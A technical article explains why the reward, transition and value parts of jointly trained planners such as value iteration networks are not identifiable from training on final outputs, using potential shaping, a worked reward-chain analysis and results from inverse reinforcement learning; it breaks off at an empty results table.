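# Non-identifiability of reward, value and transition components in jointly trained planners

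## Planners trained end to end, and what it means to identify their parts

A jointly trained planner is a neural network structured like a planning algorithm. An encoder turns the raw observation into an internal state or map. Other parts assign rewards to internal states and predict which state follows each action, and a planning computation uses these to compute values and then a final output, such as a move. Engineers name the parts after the quantities in the textbook algorithm. Training compares only the final output with a target and uses gradients from that comparison to adjust every part at once. The parts can divide the computation in many ways and still produce the same output, so the part labelled "reward" need not contain anything a person would recognise as the task's reward.

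How much the training signal determines about each part of the planner is a question of identifiability, a concept from statistics and econometrics. Stating the question precisely requires some background on planning.

### Markov decision processes and value iteration

The standard model of a multi-step task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R$, and a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by $\gamma$. Definitions differ on whether $R$ depends on the current state alone, on the state and the action, or on the next state as well. This choice can determine whether a learned reward still works when the environment changes.

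A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of future rewards expected from that state, and the optimal value $V^*$ is the highest value that any policy attains there. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a), \qquad Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big].$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ first and acting optimally afterwards. Value iteration solves the equation by starting with any guess $V_0$, substituting it into the right-hand side to get $V_1$, and repeating. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the guesses converge to $V^*$. The best action in each state is the one with the largest $Q^*$.

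A building has two rooms, and the discount factor is 0.5. In room 1, a person can leave by a side door for a reward of 3, which ends the episode, or advance to room 2 for no reward. In room 2, leaving by the side door gives a reward of 1 and advancing through the main door gives 10, and both end the episode. Value iteration starts with every value at zero. The first sweep raises the values to 3 for room 1 and 10 for room 2. In the second sweep, advancing from room 1 is worth 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, more than the 3 for leaving, so room 1's value rises to 5. Further sweeps change nothing. The best plan is to advance twice, but a planner that stopped after one sweep would leave room 1 by the side door for a reward of 3.

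### The generic planner

*Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) gives a general template for such networks. The network plans in an internal MDP. One function, $f_R$, maps the observation to the rewards of this MDP, and another, $f_P$, maps it to the transitions. In a grid world, the encoder and $f_R$ can be a single convolutional network that maps a picture to a reward map. The planning computation solves the internal MDP, and a last layer turns the resulting values into probabilities over actions. When the training data are demonstrations, the loss is large if the network puts low probability on the expert's action. Value iteration networks, the paper's own design based on this template, run the sweeps of value iteration as convolution layers.

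All the parts learn by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backward from the loss. The training program calculates how much the loss would change if each output rose slightly, then does the same for the values in the last sweep of value iteration, the sweep before it, and so on back to the rewards, the transition numbers and the encoder's weights. The program can differentiate a sweep because it consists of products, sums and maximums. At a maximum, the derivative passes only through the action with the highest value. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

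The two-room example shows why this leaves the parts loosely determined. Suppose the target for room 1 is 6 and the network outputs 5. Any one of three changes would close the gap: adding 1 to the reward for advancing from room 1, adding 2 to the reward for the main door, or raising the weight on the passage between the rooms from 0.5 to 0.6. The first two change the reward part and the third changes the transition part, but all three reduce the loss on this one number equally. Tamar and colleagues acknowledged that the learned rewards and transitions in their grid-world example were not necessarily the true ones. They relied on an optimal plan in the internal MDP still avoiding the obstacles and reaching the goal.

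According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), "end to end" in reinforcement learning means only that the model and the agent train together from scratch, not that they are tightly coupled. The phrase therefore does not specify how much training constrains each component. Some systems add a separate loss that compares the predicted reward with the reward from the environment. A component is grounded if it has its own loss of this kind, and ungrounded if it receives gradients only through the final output. The reward map in a value iteration network is ungrounded, as are the internal rewards in the predictron, a network that predicts returns and chooses no actions.

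### Identifiability and observational equivalence

A network with weights $\theta$ produces output $f_\theta(x)$ on input $x$, where $\theta$ includes all the weights. Two settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are observationally equivalent on a set of inputs if $f_\theta(x) = f_{\theta'}(x)$ for every $x$ in the set. A component is identifiable from that set if it is the same in all settings that are observationally equivalent on the set.

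Strict uniqueness is usually too strong a requirement, so a weaker version is more useful. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) say that a data source determines the reward $R$ up to a family of transformations $T$ when two rewards produce the same data if and only if some member of $T$ turns one into the other. They assume unlimited data, so the remaining ambiguity does not come from small samples. They also separate the ambiguity of a data source from the ambiguity that an application tolerates. The ambiguity doesn't matter for an application if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result there. A reward that fits the data can therefore be good enough for one application and useless for another.

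Identifiability has a local version that one can compute. At a minimum, the loss curves upwards along some directions in parameter space and is flat along others. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) measures the error in a learned reward with the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so errors along flat directions add nothing to the total. (Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour.) The measured error shrinks at a fast rate, in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, but this result covers only the directions in which the loss curves.

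People often confuse several situations in which two settings fit the data equally well. In one, the settings give the same output on every possible input. No input-output data can distinguish them, and the only remedies are a different architecture, an extra loss or a convention for choosing one of the equivalent settings.

Agreement on the training data alone is a much weaker condition. If every demonstration starts in room 2, the data don't constrain the numbers for room 1, but one demonstration from room 1 would. The same thing happens on a larger scale in learned models of environments. Under the bounds in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026), a model can predict accurately along the trajectories of the policy that gathered the data while making substantially larger errors about actions that this policy rarely tried. In principle, more varied data would fix this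 problem.

Rewards can also differ only in their unit. Multiplying all rewards by 7 multiplies all values by 7 and leaves the best action unchanged. A reward known up to its unit can reasonably be called known, just as a temperature is known whether it is given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Whether the unit is free depends on the planner's output. Training on a target for the value itself fixes the unit. If the output is a set of action probabilities computed by a softmax (a formula that turns differences in $Q$ into odds), a factor of 7 makes the planner favor its best action more strongly, which can be detected in the data unless a trainable last layer divides by 7 again. Internal coordinates have a similar freedom. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), a study of a self-supervised method for training encoders, the learned coordinates can be a rotated or reflected copy of the true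 ones. This doesn't affect planning as long as the encoder, the transition model and the cost all use the same copy.

### Potential shaping

Changes of unit are easy to spot, but a much larger family of harmless-looking changes comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding bonus rewards to guide a learner. These bonuses can backfire, as an example in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows. A bicycle moves along a row of states, with a reward of −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal makes a step forward worth +2, while a step back is still worth −1. The bicycle therefore gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, so without discounting it does best by repeating this for ever.

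Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the original *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which bonuses are safe. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

For the bicycle, a step back now forfeits what the step forward earned. The general proof follows one trajectory $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ and adds up the discounted bonuses:

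$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \big(\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big).$$

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, and the sum telescopes to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. As Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) note in *Calculus on MDPs*, the first of these two terms vanishes when the trajectory runs on for ever, $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded. (For episodes that end, setting $\Phi$ to zero in the final state does the same job.) What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever happened in between. Averaging over the trajectories of any policy $\pi$ gives

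$$V'^{\pi}(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

All actions in a state lose the same amount, so their ranking and even the gaps between them stay as they were.

The Bellman equation leads to the same place, and Klassen spells out the steps. Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the equation for $Q^*$, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the expectation:

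$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big].$$

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with $Q^* - \Phi$ in place of the unknown. The equation has only one solution, so $Q^* - \Phi$ is the solution.

In the two rooms, give room 2 a potential of 8 and room 1 and the exit a potential of 0:

| State and action | Reward | Shaped reward | $Q^*$ | Shaped $Q^*$ |
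|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1, leave | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Room 1, advance | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Room 2, leave | 1 | −7 | 1 | −7 |
| Room 2, advance | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

The best plan is still to advance twice, and the value of room 1 is unchanged, but most of the reward has moved from the main door to the passage between the rooms.

The equivalence is exact only when planning runs to convergence. With a fixed number of sweeps, the end term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved for several learning algorithms that shaping is equivalent to shifting the initial $Q$-values. The same algebra applies to value iteration, so the shaped planner tracks the original sweep by sweep if its initial values are lower by $\Phi$. But networks normally start both from zero. After one sweep on the shaped table, advancing from room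 1 scores 4 and leaving scores 3, whereas leaving still scores higher on the original table. A one-sweep network that imitates the correct route would therefore fit with the shaped table but not with the original one, which shows that a shallow planner can distinguish between equivalent rewards and still favour the misleading one.

Ng and colleagues showed that any reward transformation other than potential shaping and positive scaling may change which policy is optimal, unless one knows more about the MDP. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) restates the theorem that, for softmax behaviour in a fixed environment, two rewards on states and actions give the same policy exactly when they differ by a potential term. Knowing only which actions are optimal leaves more rewards possible. In the original table, the reward could be any amount below 10 for leaving room 2, and any amount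 below 5 for leaving room 1, without changing the best route.

Econometricians usually resolve the ambiguity in rewards by assuming that the reward of one action in each state is known, a method Kang also sets out. Behaviour then determines all the other rewards. But the proof also assumes that the transitions and the discount are known, and a jointly trained planner has to learn its transitions along with its rewards. Tamar and colleagues cite this joint learning as a fundamental difference between their networks and inverse reinforcement learning. Learning the transitions as well can only add to the ambiguity, though the architecture can reduce it. For example, a reward map with one number per cell cannot represent a bonus that depends on the next cell, which excludes many potentials. Results for inverse reinforcement learning are therefore a guide to what can go wrong in a jointly trained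 planner, but each architecture needs its own analysis.

### Reading, reusing and editing a reward component

A separate reward component is attractive because it would put a system's objective in one place, where people could inspect it, correct it by hand or move it into another system. Otherwise, they have to infer the objective from behaviour. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) describes two drawbacks of testing a learned reward by training a policy on it. The training can take a lot of computation, and if the policy does badly, nobody can tell whether the reward or the training was at fault. Inspecting the reward directly would avoid both problems.

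Reading a component means inspecting its output to infer what the system pursues. Anyone who took the shaped table at face value would conclude that the passage between the rooms is the main attraction and that the side door in room 2 is a hazard. Both conclusions are false of the original task, even though the behaviour is the same. Jenner and Gleave encountered this problem on a 10 × 10 grid where a single goal square gives a reward of 1. Shaping based on the distance to the goal made the picture of the reward much harder to understand, and random shaping made it especially confusing. They then searched the family of potential-shaped rewards for a sparse or smooth member, which recovered something close to the original in these hand-made cases. The method did much less well on grid-world rewards learned from demonstrations or preference comparisons, which they took as a sign that the learned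 rewards differed from the true reward by more than shaping.

Other tools probe the component as they would any network. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) used hand-made inputs and saliency maps, which show the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. It found that a reward learned in a grid world depended mainly on the picture of the next state and hardly on that of the current one, so the reward seemed to use a different algorithm from the expected one. Such checks help explain how the component computes its output, but a shaped reward could pass them with its meaning still undetermined.

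Reusing a component means giving it to another planner or using it in another environment. Suppose a builder reroutes the passage, so that advancing from room 1 now leads straight outside and gives no reward. With the original rewards, a new planner leaves by the side door and gets 3. The shaped table, indexed by state and action, still lists 4 for "advance", so a planner using it advances and gets nothing. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) make the general argument in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward on states and actions that includes a potential's shaping term also encodes the old transitions. Jenner and Gleave treat shaped rewards as equivalent even when the dynamics change. The two positions are compatible because Jenner and Gleave's rewards also depend on the next state, so the bonus for advancing changes with the new destination (here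 it falls to 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0).

That rescue assumes that the component gives the right number for a transition that never occurred in training, but training doesn't ensure this. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data depend on the reward only through $Q$-values, or through anything computed from them, a reward can fit the data perfectly and still have arbitrary expected payoffs in the new environment at every state and action where the transitions differ. Restricting the reward to depend on the current state alone can help. Fu and colleagues combined that restriction with a separate term to absorb the shaping, and their learned rewards still produced optimal or near-optimal behaviour after the dynamics changed, while methods that ignored shaping failed. But according to Kang, the method is guaranteed to work only if, besides the state-only reward, transitions are deterministic, the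 states meet a condition on how they connect, and training reaches its exact optimum.

Editing means changing a component in order to change behaviour, and the result depends on the kind of edit. Suppose an editor wants to remove the reward for the main door. In the original table, overwriting the 10 with a 0 makes leaving room 1 the best choice. In the shaped table, overwriting the corresponding 2 with a 0 changes nothing, and the planner still advances twice. Subtracting 10 works in both tables. Unlike setting an absolute value, this kind of adjustment carries over between shaped versions of a reward, because a potential term added to an edited reward is still only a potential term. The editor still has to know the reward's scale. If training had produced the shaped table multiplied by 7, subtracting 10 would not change the route.

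The editor also has to know which internal state is which. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) contains a direct test of this in tasks where an agent only partially observes its state. The researchers learned transition and observation probabilities from data, added a new reward to the learned model, and scored a planner by how much of that reward it collected. In a hallway task, they placed the reward on the internal state from which a move left would most likely lead to observing the left end of the hallway, and a move right to observing the right end. They chose this task and a noisier variant because their method can fully recover the transition and observation matrices in both.

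## The smallest case: a reward chain fitted only to its values

The planner in the two-room building had the correct transitions, and only its rewards were in doubt. A jointly trained planner has to learn both. *Understanding End-to-End Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods as Implicit Parameterization* (Gehring, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2021) analyses a very small network that learns the rewards and transitions of a Markov reward chain. The chain has $n$ states, a reward for each, and a probability of moving from each state to every other, but no actions. The network stores the rewards as a vector $w$ and the transitions as an $n \times n$ table of unrestricted numbers (logits). A softmax turns each row of the table into probabilities, which gives the transition matrix $P$. The network's internal discount is written $\eta$ instead of $\gamma$ because it may differ from the discount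 behind the training data. The researchers set $\eta$ by hand for each run, though a network could also learn it.

The values of the chain satisfy $v = w + \eta P v$, so

$$v = (I - \eta P)^{-1} w,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse exists whenever $\eta$ is below 1. Training compares $v$ with target values and does nothing else, so both $w$ and $P$ are ungrounded.

### Every transition matrix can fit

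Call the target values $v^*$. Choose any $P$ at all and set

$$w = (I - \eta P)\,v^*.$$

These rewards reproduce the targets exactly. Each of the $n$ rows of $P$ must sum to 1, which leaves $n(n-1)$ free numbers, and each choice of them determines exactly one $w$. The exact solutions therefore form a family with $n(n-1)$ dimensions, which is 2 for a chain of two states and 90 for a chain of ten. If the network also learns $\eta$, the family has one more dimension. Extra data cannot shrink the family, because the $n$ values are the only outputs and every member reproduces all of them. Potential shaping is not the source of this freedom, since it would change the values.

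Take two states with target values 10 and 5, and $\eta = 0.9$. (A softmax reaches probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 only in the limit, but it can come as close as one likes.)

| Transitions | Reward of state 1 | Reward of state 2 | Change in the two values if someone adds 1 to state 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state stays put | 1 | 0.5 | 0 and +10 |
| The states swap | 5.5 | −4 | +4.74 and +5.26 |
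| Both go to state 1 | 1 | −4 | 0 and +1 |

The second state's reward can change sign while every value stays the same. If state 2 always leads to state 1, its discounted future value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so its reward must be −4 to give a total of 5. If it always leads back to itself, its discounted future value is 4.5, so its reward must be 0.5. The reward is negative when the probability of moving from state 2 to state 1 is above 1/9, and positive when it is below.

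The values do limit the rewards to some extent. The expected value of the next state has to lie between the lowest and the highest value in the chain, so

$$v_i^* - \eta \max_j v_j^* \;\le\; w_i \;\le\; v_i^* - \eta \min_j v_j^*.$$

In the example, state 1's reward lies between 1 and 5.5 and state 2's between −4 and 0.5, so state 1 always has the larger reward. With three states, even this order isn't guaranteed. If the target values are 10, 9 and 0, state 1 can have a reward of 1 if it transitions to itself, while state 2 has a reward of 9 if it transitions to state 3.

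The fitted rewards are also unreliable for reuse and editing. The rewards 5.5 and −4 fit the values perfectly when the transitions swap the two states, but a new planner whose states stay put would compute values of 55 and −40 from them. The last column of the table shows that one small increase in a state's reward raises that state's value by between 1 and 10. Nobody could predict this effect from the reward vector or from the chain's outputs before the edit. Fu and colleagues had some success by making the reward depend on the current state alone. The chain's rewards already have that restriction, but the values still don't determine them, because the transitions can change to compensate.

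### How the gradients divide the error

Since many solutions fit, the training procedure has to pick one, and the gradients show how. Write $e = v - v^*$ for the errors and $L = \tfrac12 \lVert e \rVert^2$ for the loss. Suppose the rewards change by a small $dw$ and the transitions by a small $dP$. Differentiating $v = w + \eta P v$ gives

$$dv = dw + \eta\, dP\, v + \eta P\, dv, \qquad\text{so}\qquad dv = (I - \eta P)^{-1}\big(dw + \eta\, dP\, v\big).$$

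The loss changes by $e^\top dv$. With the shorthand $g = (I - \eta P)^{-\top} e$, the two gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = g_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial P_{ij}} = \eta\, g_i\, v_j.$$

The inverse equals $I + \eta P + \eta^2 P^2 + \dots$, so $g_i$ sums the errors of all states from which the chain can reach state $i$, each weighted by the probability of reaching $i$ and discounted for the delay. The reward of state $i$ receives this propagated error unchanged, and the transition from $i$ to $j$ receives it multiplied by $\eta v_j$. Neither formula contains a measured reward or an observed transition.

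Gehring and colleagues derive the same gradients in their appendix, with an extra factor from the softmax. The gradient for the logit behind $P_{ij}$ is $\eta\, g_i P_{ij}(v_j - \bar v_i)$, where $\bar v_i$ is the expected value of the state after $i$. Changing a logit therefore has an effect only if $v_j$ differs from $\bar v_i$.

Training on the two-state example can start with both rewards at 0 and all transition probabilities at 0.5. The values are then 0 and the errors −10 and −5. Here

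$$(I - 0.9P)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 5.5 & 4.5 \\ 4.5 & 5.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = \begin{pmatrix} -77.5 \\ -72.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With a step size of 0.01, the rewards become 0.775 and 0.725. The transitions do not change, because their gradient has the current values as a factor, and these are all 0. The new values are 7.525 and 7.475. The step removes all of the error the two states shared, but only a hundredth of the difference between their errors.

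From there the outcome depends on how fast the transitions learn. Suppose training continues in very small steps, and let $c$ be the step size for the logits divided by the step size for the rewards. The average error stays at zero, and by symmetry both states always have the same probability $p$ of staying put. Let $r$ be the gap between the two rewards and $D = r/(1.9 - 1.8p)$ the gap between the two values. The gradients above then imply

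$$\frac{d}{dr}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.9\,c\,p(1-p)\,D.$$

Integrating from the position after the first step until $D$ reaches its target of 5 gives the end of training:

| Step size for the transitions | Probability of staying put | Reward of state 1 | Reward of state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (transitions frozen) | 0.50 | 3.25 | −1.75 |
| Same as for the rewards | 0.74 | 2.16 | −0.66 |
| Ten times that for the rewards | 0.91 | 1.39 | 0.11 |

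All three runs start from the same parameters and end with values of exactly 10 and 5. Raising only the transition step size changes the second state's learned reward from negative to slightly positive. Step size is normally chosen for training speed, and few people would think to check it when interpreting a reward.

Which solution training reaches depends as much on the starting point. At every member of the solution family, $e = 0$ makes $g$ and both gradients zero, so a run that starts there stays there. If training changes the transitions very slowly, the rewards end near $(I - \eta P_0)v^*$, where $P_0$ is the initial transition matrix. A chain that starts with both states leading almost surely to state 1 would then end with rewards near 1 and −4.

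### Quantities that training leaves unchanged

Researchers have studied this dependence on the starting point most closely in networks simpler than planners. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) solved the training dynamics of a linear network with one hidden neuron, which multiplies its input by one set of weights and the result by one more number. When the input is one-dimensional, the network has two numbers to learn, and only their product affects the output. If the target product is 6, then 3 × 2, 2 × 3 and 1 × 6 all fit. With equal learning rates, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) keeps the difference between the squares of the two numbers constant. If both numbers are positive, a run that starts with a difference of 5 must end at 3 and 2, and one that starts with a difference of −5 must end at 2 and 3. If the learning rates differ, each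 square in the conserved difference is multiplied by a factor that depends on them, so changing a learning rate also changes the endpoint.

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, gave algorithms that count the independent conserved quantities of a given network. These quantities do not always determine where training ends. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, describe a linear network with two 2 × 2 weight matrices. Its weights can change continuously in four independent ways without changing its output, but gradient flow conserves only three independent quantities. Three quantities cannot identify a single point in a four-dimensional family, so finding the endpoint requires following the whole training path.

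The reward chain has similar conserved quantities. The softmax gradients in each row sum to zero, so each row of logits keeps its initial sum. But adding a constant to a whole row doesn't change the probabilities, so these $n$ conserved sums don't help predict how much of the fit will come from changing the rewards and how much from changing the transitions.

### The values converge, whatever the parts do

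For the values, Gehring and colleagues proved a strong result. If a program stores the values in a table and trains them directly, gradient flow moves them by $dv/dt = -\nabla L(v)$. When the same values come out of a reward chain, the movement is

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -M\,\nabla L(v), \qquad M = (I - \eta P)^{-1}\big(I + \eta^2 D_v\big)(I - \eta P)^{-\top}.$$

The matrix $M$ is a preconditioner, so it rescales and mixes the components of the gradient before the update. The $I$ in the middle bracket comes from the rewards, and the diagonal matrix $D_v$ comes from the transitions. Each entry of $D_v$ measures how strongly one state's expected next value responds to that state's logits.

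The theorem also bounds the smallest eigenvalue of $M$ below by a positive constant $k$ that does not depend on time. The loss therefore falls at a rate of at least $k\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$. It cannot fall below zero, so the gradient must vanish in the limit. The loss is convex in the values, so any point where its gradient with respect to them vanishes is a global minimum. Training thus reaches the best possible values from any initialisation, even though the loss is not convex in the rewards and logits. According to the appendix, every stationary point in those variables is also a global minimum.

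The proof is only about $v$. Rewards and transitions enter it only through $M$, and they can take any values that keep $M$ positive. The proof even covers logits that grow without limit, in which case the entries of $P$ approach 0 or 1. So if repeated runs all reach zero loss and the same values, we still can't tell whether they learned the same rewards.

The theorems do explain why engineers might build values out of a chain. The part of the error that all states share shrinks at a rate proportional to $1/(1-\eta)^2$, which is 100 for $\eta = 0.9$, so a step size of 0.01 removed the shared error in the two-state example in one step. Errors of the same sign in every state are common because value estimates often start near zero everywhere.

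Gehring and colleagues tested this in three small domains:

- a chain task with 11 states, in which the agent earns 10 for persisting to the end or 1 for giving up early
- four connected rooms on a grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal
- mountain car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get over a hill

In each task, they fixed a slightly random policy, recorded its returns and fitted values to them, both directly and through a reward chain. They then added a constant of up to 1 to every reward. This made the shared error at the start of training larger in the chain task and the four rooms. It made the error smaller in mountain car, where every step before the goal has a reward of −1 and the constant moves that reward closer to zero. In all three tasks, a larger error at the start reduced the final accuracy of the direct fit much more than that of the reward chain, as the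 theory predicted. A version with four internal actions behaved similarly. These results all concern errors in the values, and the researchers did not compare the learned rewards and transitions with the real ones.

They tried internal discounts of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.975, and the best of them was not necessarily the true discount (0.9 in the first two domains, 0.99 in mountain car). This has a consequence for anyone who hopes that training will happen to find the true model. The true rewards $r$ satisfy $r = (I - \gamma P)v$. If the network somehow learned the true transitions, the rewards that fit would be

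$$w = r + (\gamma - \eta)\,P v,$$

which differ from the true ones wherever the expected next value is not zero. In the first row of the two-state table, raising $\eta$ from 0.9 to 0.95 halves both rewards, to 0.5 and 0.25. A designer who tunes $\eta$ for accuracy can thus remove the true rewards and transitions, taken together, from the set of solutions.

### Fixing one part

Fixing some of the parts reduces the ambiguity. If $P$ and $\eta$ are known, only one reward vector fits the values. Knowing $w$ and $\eta$ does not always determine $P$, because the equation $v = w + \eta Pv$ gives only the expected value of the next state, $(v_i - w_i)/\eta$, which is one condition on each row of $P$. With two states of different value, this is enough to determine $P$. With three states worth 10, 5 and 0, an expected next value of 5 could mean a certain move to the second state or an equal chance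 of moving to the first or third. In general, $n(n-2)$ dimensions of $P$ remain free.

Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, closes this gap by assuming deterministic transitions. The next state must then be one whose value equals the computed number, and if no two states have the same value, there is only one candidate. If the values of every two states differ by more than $\delta$, the method still finds every successor as long as the value estimates are off by less than $\delta/(2/\gamma + 2)$. With $\delta = 5$ and a discount of 0.9, that allows an error of about 1.2. On a 5 × 5 grid with random rewards and precisely computed values, the method recovered the result of every action in every cell.

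When two states have the same value, the method returns a set of candidates, which Adamczyk suggests narrowing with value functions from other tasks in the same environment. This works because he assumes that the reward of each task is known. If a planner instead learned a separate ungrounded reward for each task, any $P$ could still fit all of them, with $w = (I - \eta P)v^*$ computed separately for each. The extra tasks therefore help to identify the transitions only if something outside the planner fixes the rewards.

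### Leaving the model unidentified on purpose

Others don't regard the ambiguity as a fault. In *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2022) train a model of the environment so that an agent using it earns high returns. An inner loop computes the $Q$-values that are optimal under the learned model. An outer loop changes the model so that these $Q$-values lead to high returns in the real environment, or satisfy the real Bellman equation. The outer loss uses real rewards, but the training never compares the model's own reward with them. The researchers state that their method cannot identify the true model, and they count this as an advantage because a network too small to describe the environment correctly can use its capacity for whatever matters for choosing actions.

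Their experiments support that claim for small or otherwise inadequate models. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, models with few hidden units achieved higher returns when trained for returns than when trained to predict accurately. Yet the models trained for returns predicted the next state worse than an untrained network did, with a squared error of 4.3 to 17.8 across model sizes, against 1.5 for random weights. The researchers got similar results on the simulated robot HalfCheetah, and when they padded the observations with random noise. The case for training for returns weakens as the model grows, because a model with enough capacity can both predict accurately and support good decisions.

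They also print a learned model next to the true one, for an environment with two states and two actions, each numbered 0 and 1, and a discount of 0.9. The optimal $Q$-values are the same in both. In the true environment, action 1 in state 1 gives a reward of 0.50 and leads to state 0 99% of the time. In the learned model, the same action gives a reward of −1.04 and has to leave the agent in state 1 to match the printed $Q$-values.

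None of this harms an agent that only has to act well in this environment, but repairing just one part of the model can. Suppose an engineer notices the wrong rewards and replaces all four with the true ones, but leaves the learned transitions unchanged. In the repaired model, state 1 gives a reward of 0.50 at every step forever, so its value is 5, and action 1 in state 0 leads straight to it. The planner now assigns that action a value of 4.40 and the alternative 3.51. In the real environment, action 1 almost always leaves the agent in state 0, and the alternative is the better choice, which is how the planner ranked them before the repair.

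## Value iteration networks: walls stored in the reward map

In the two-state model that Nikishin and colleagues reported, wrong rewards and wrong transitions compensated for each other, although the architecture could have represented the correct ones. By contrast, the transition model in a value iteration network cannot represent the walls on a map, so the network has to encode them in the reward map.

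### From a picture to a move

The main test that Tamar and colleagues used is a grid with randomly placed obstacles, a goal, and an agent that can move in eight directions. The network receives the agent's position and a picture with two channels, one marking the obstacles and the other the goal. It chooses a move as follows:

1. The encoder $f_R$ turns the picture into a reward map with one number per cell. It has one layer of 150 filters, each 3 × 3 cells in size, and a second layer with a single 3 × 3 filter. Each reward therefore depends only on the 5 × 5 patch around its cell.
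2. The planner has ten internal actions, each with one 3 × 3 kernel for the reward map and another for the current value map, which starts at zero. Convolving the maps with these kernels gives ten scores for every cell.
3. The highest of the ten scores becomes the cell's new value.
4. The planner repeats steps 2 and 3 with the same kernels. The number of sweeps, $K$, is 10 for 8 × 8 grids, 20 for 16 × 16 and 36 for 28 × 28, so that the goal's value has time to spread across the map.
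5. The readout takes the ten scores at the agent's cell and discards the rest. A trainable layer with a softmax turns them into probabilities for the eight moves.

The expert demonstrations are seven shortest paths on each of 5,000 random grids, and every move on a path is one training target.

Ishida and Henriques (2021), in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, write one sweep as

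$$Q^{(k)}_{a,s} = \sum_{\delta}\Big(P^R_{a,\delta}\,\hat R_{s+\delta} + P^V_{a,\delta}\,V^{(k-1)}_{s+\delta}\Big), \qquad V^{(k)}_s = \max_a Q^{(k)}_{a,s}.$$

Here $s$ is a cell, $\delta$ runs over the cell itself and its eight neighbours, $\hat R$ is the reward map, and $P^R$ and $P^V$ are the two kernels. Ordinary value iteration multiplies both the rewards and the discounted values by the same transition probabilities. The network learns a separate set of numbers for each, without constraining either set to be probabilities. A sensible value kernel for "move north-west" would have the discount factor in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Tamar and colleagues initialised their kernels this way in a separate continuous-control experiment, where they had few training maps.

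### Why the walls have to go into the reward map

The same kernels apply at every cell. If one cell has free ground to its east and another has a wall there, moving east in the real grid works from the first and fails from the second, but the kernel for "east" passes the eastern neighbour's value back to both. The wall cell has already received value from the cells behind it, so the goal's value propagates through the wall. Only a low number in the reward map at the wall cell can reduce this flow.

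The general template allows transitions that depend on the picture, but the grid-world network doesn't use this option. Tamar and colleagues remark in a footnote that the network still plans successful routes "by appropriately shaping the reward". The penalty on a wall cell has to change the best plan, which under these kernels would otherwise be a straight line to the goal, so this is not potential shaping.

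Ishida and Henriques list further differences from ordinary value iteration. For each cell, the maximum in step 3 includes moves that are impossible from there. The reward also doesn't depend on the action, so the network cannot penalise a particular crossing between two cells. To represent a thin fence between two free cells, for example, the encoder would have to penalise one of the cells, even for an agent that enters it from an open side.

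One other network in the original work, which navigates between the pages of a website, doesn't have this problem because Tamar and colleagues fixed its transitions to the known links of a smaller version of the site. The transitions already exclude missing links, so the reward only has to measure how well a page matches the query.

### Success rates and the plotted map

On new grids, a run counted as a success if it reached the goal without hitting an obstacle. Tamar and colleagues compared their network with two image networks that have no planning module:

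| Grid | Value iteration network | Convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
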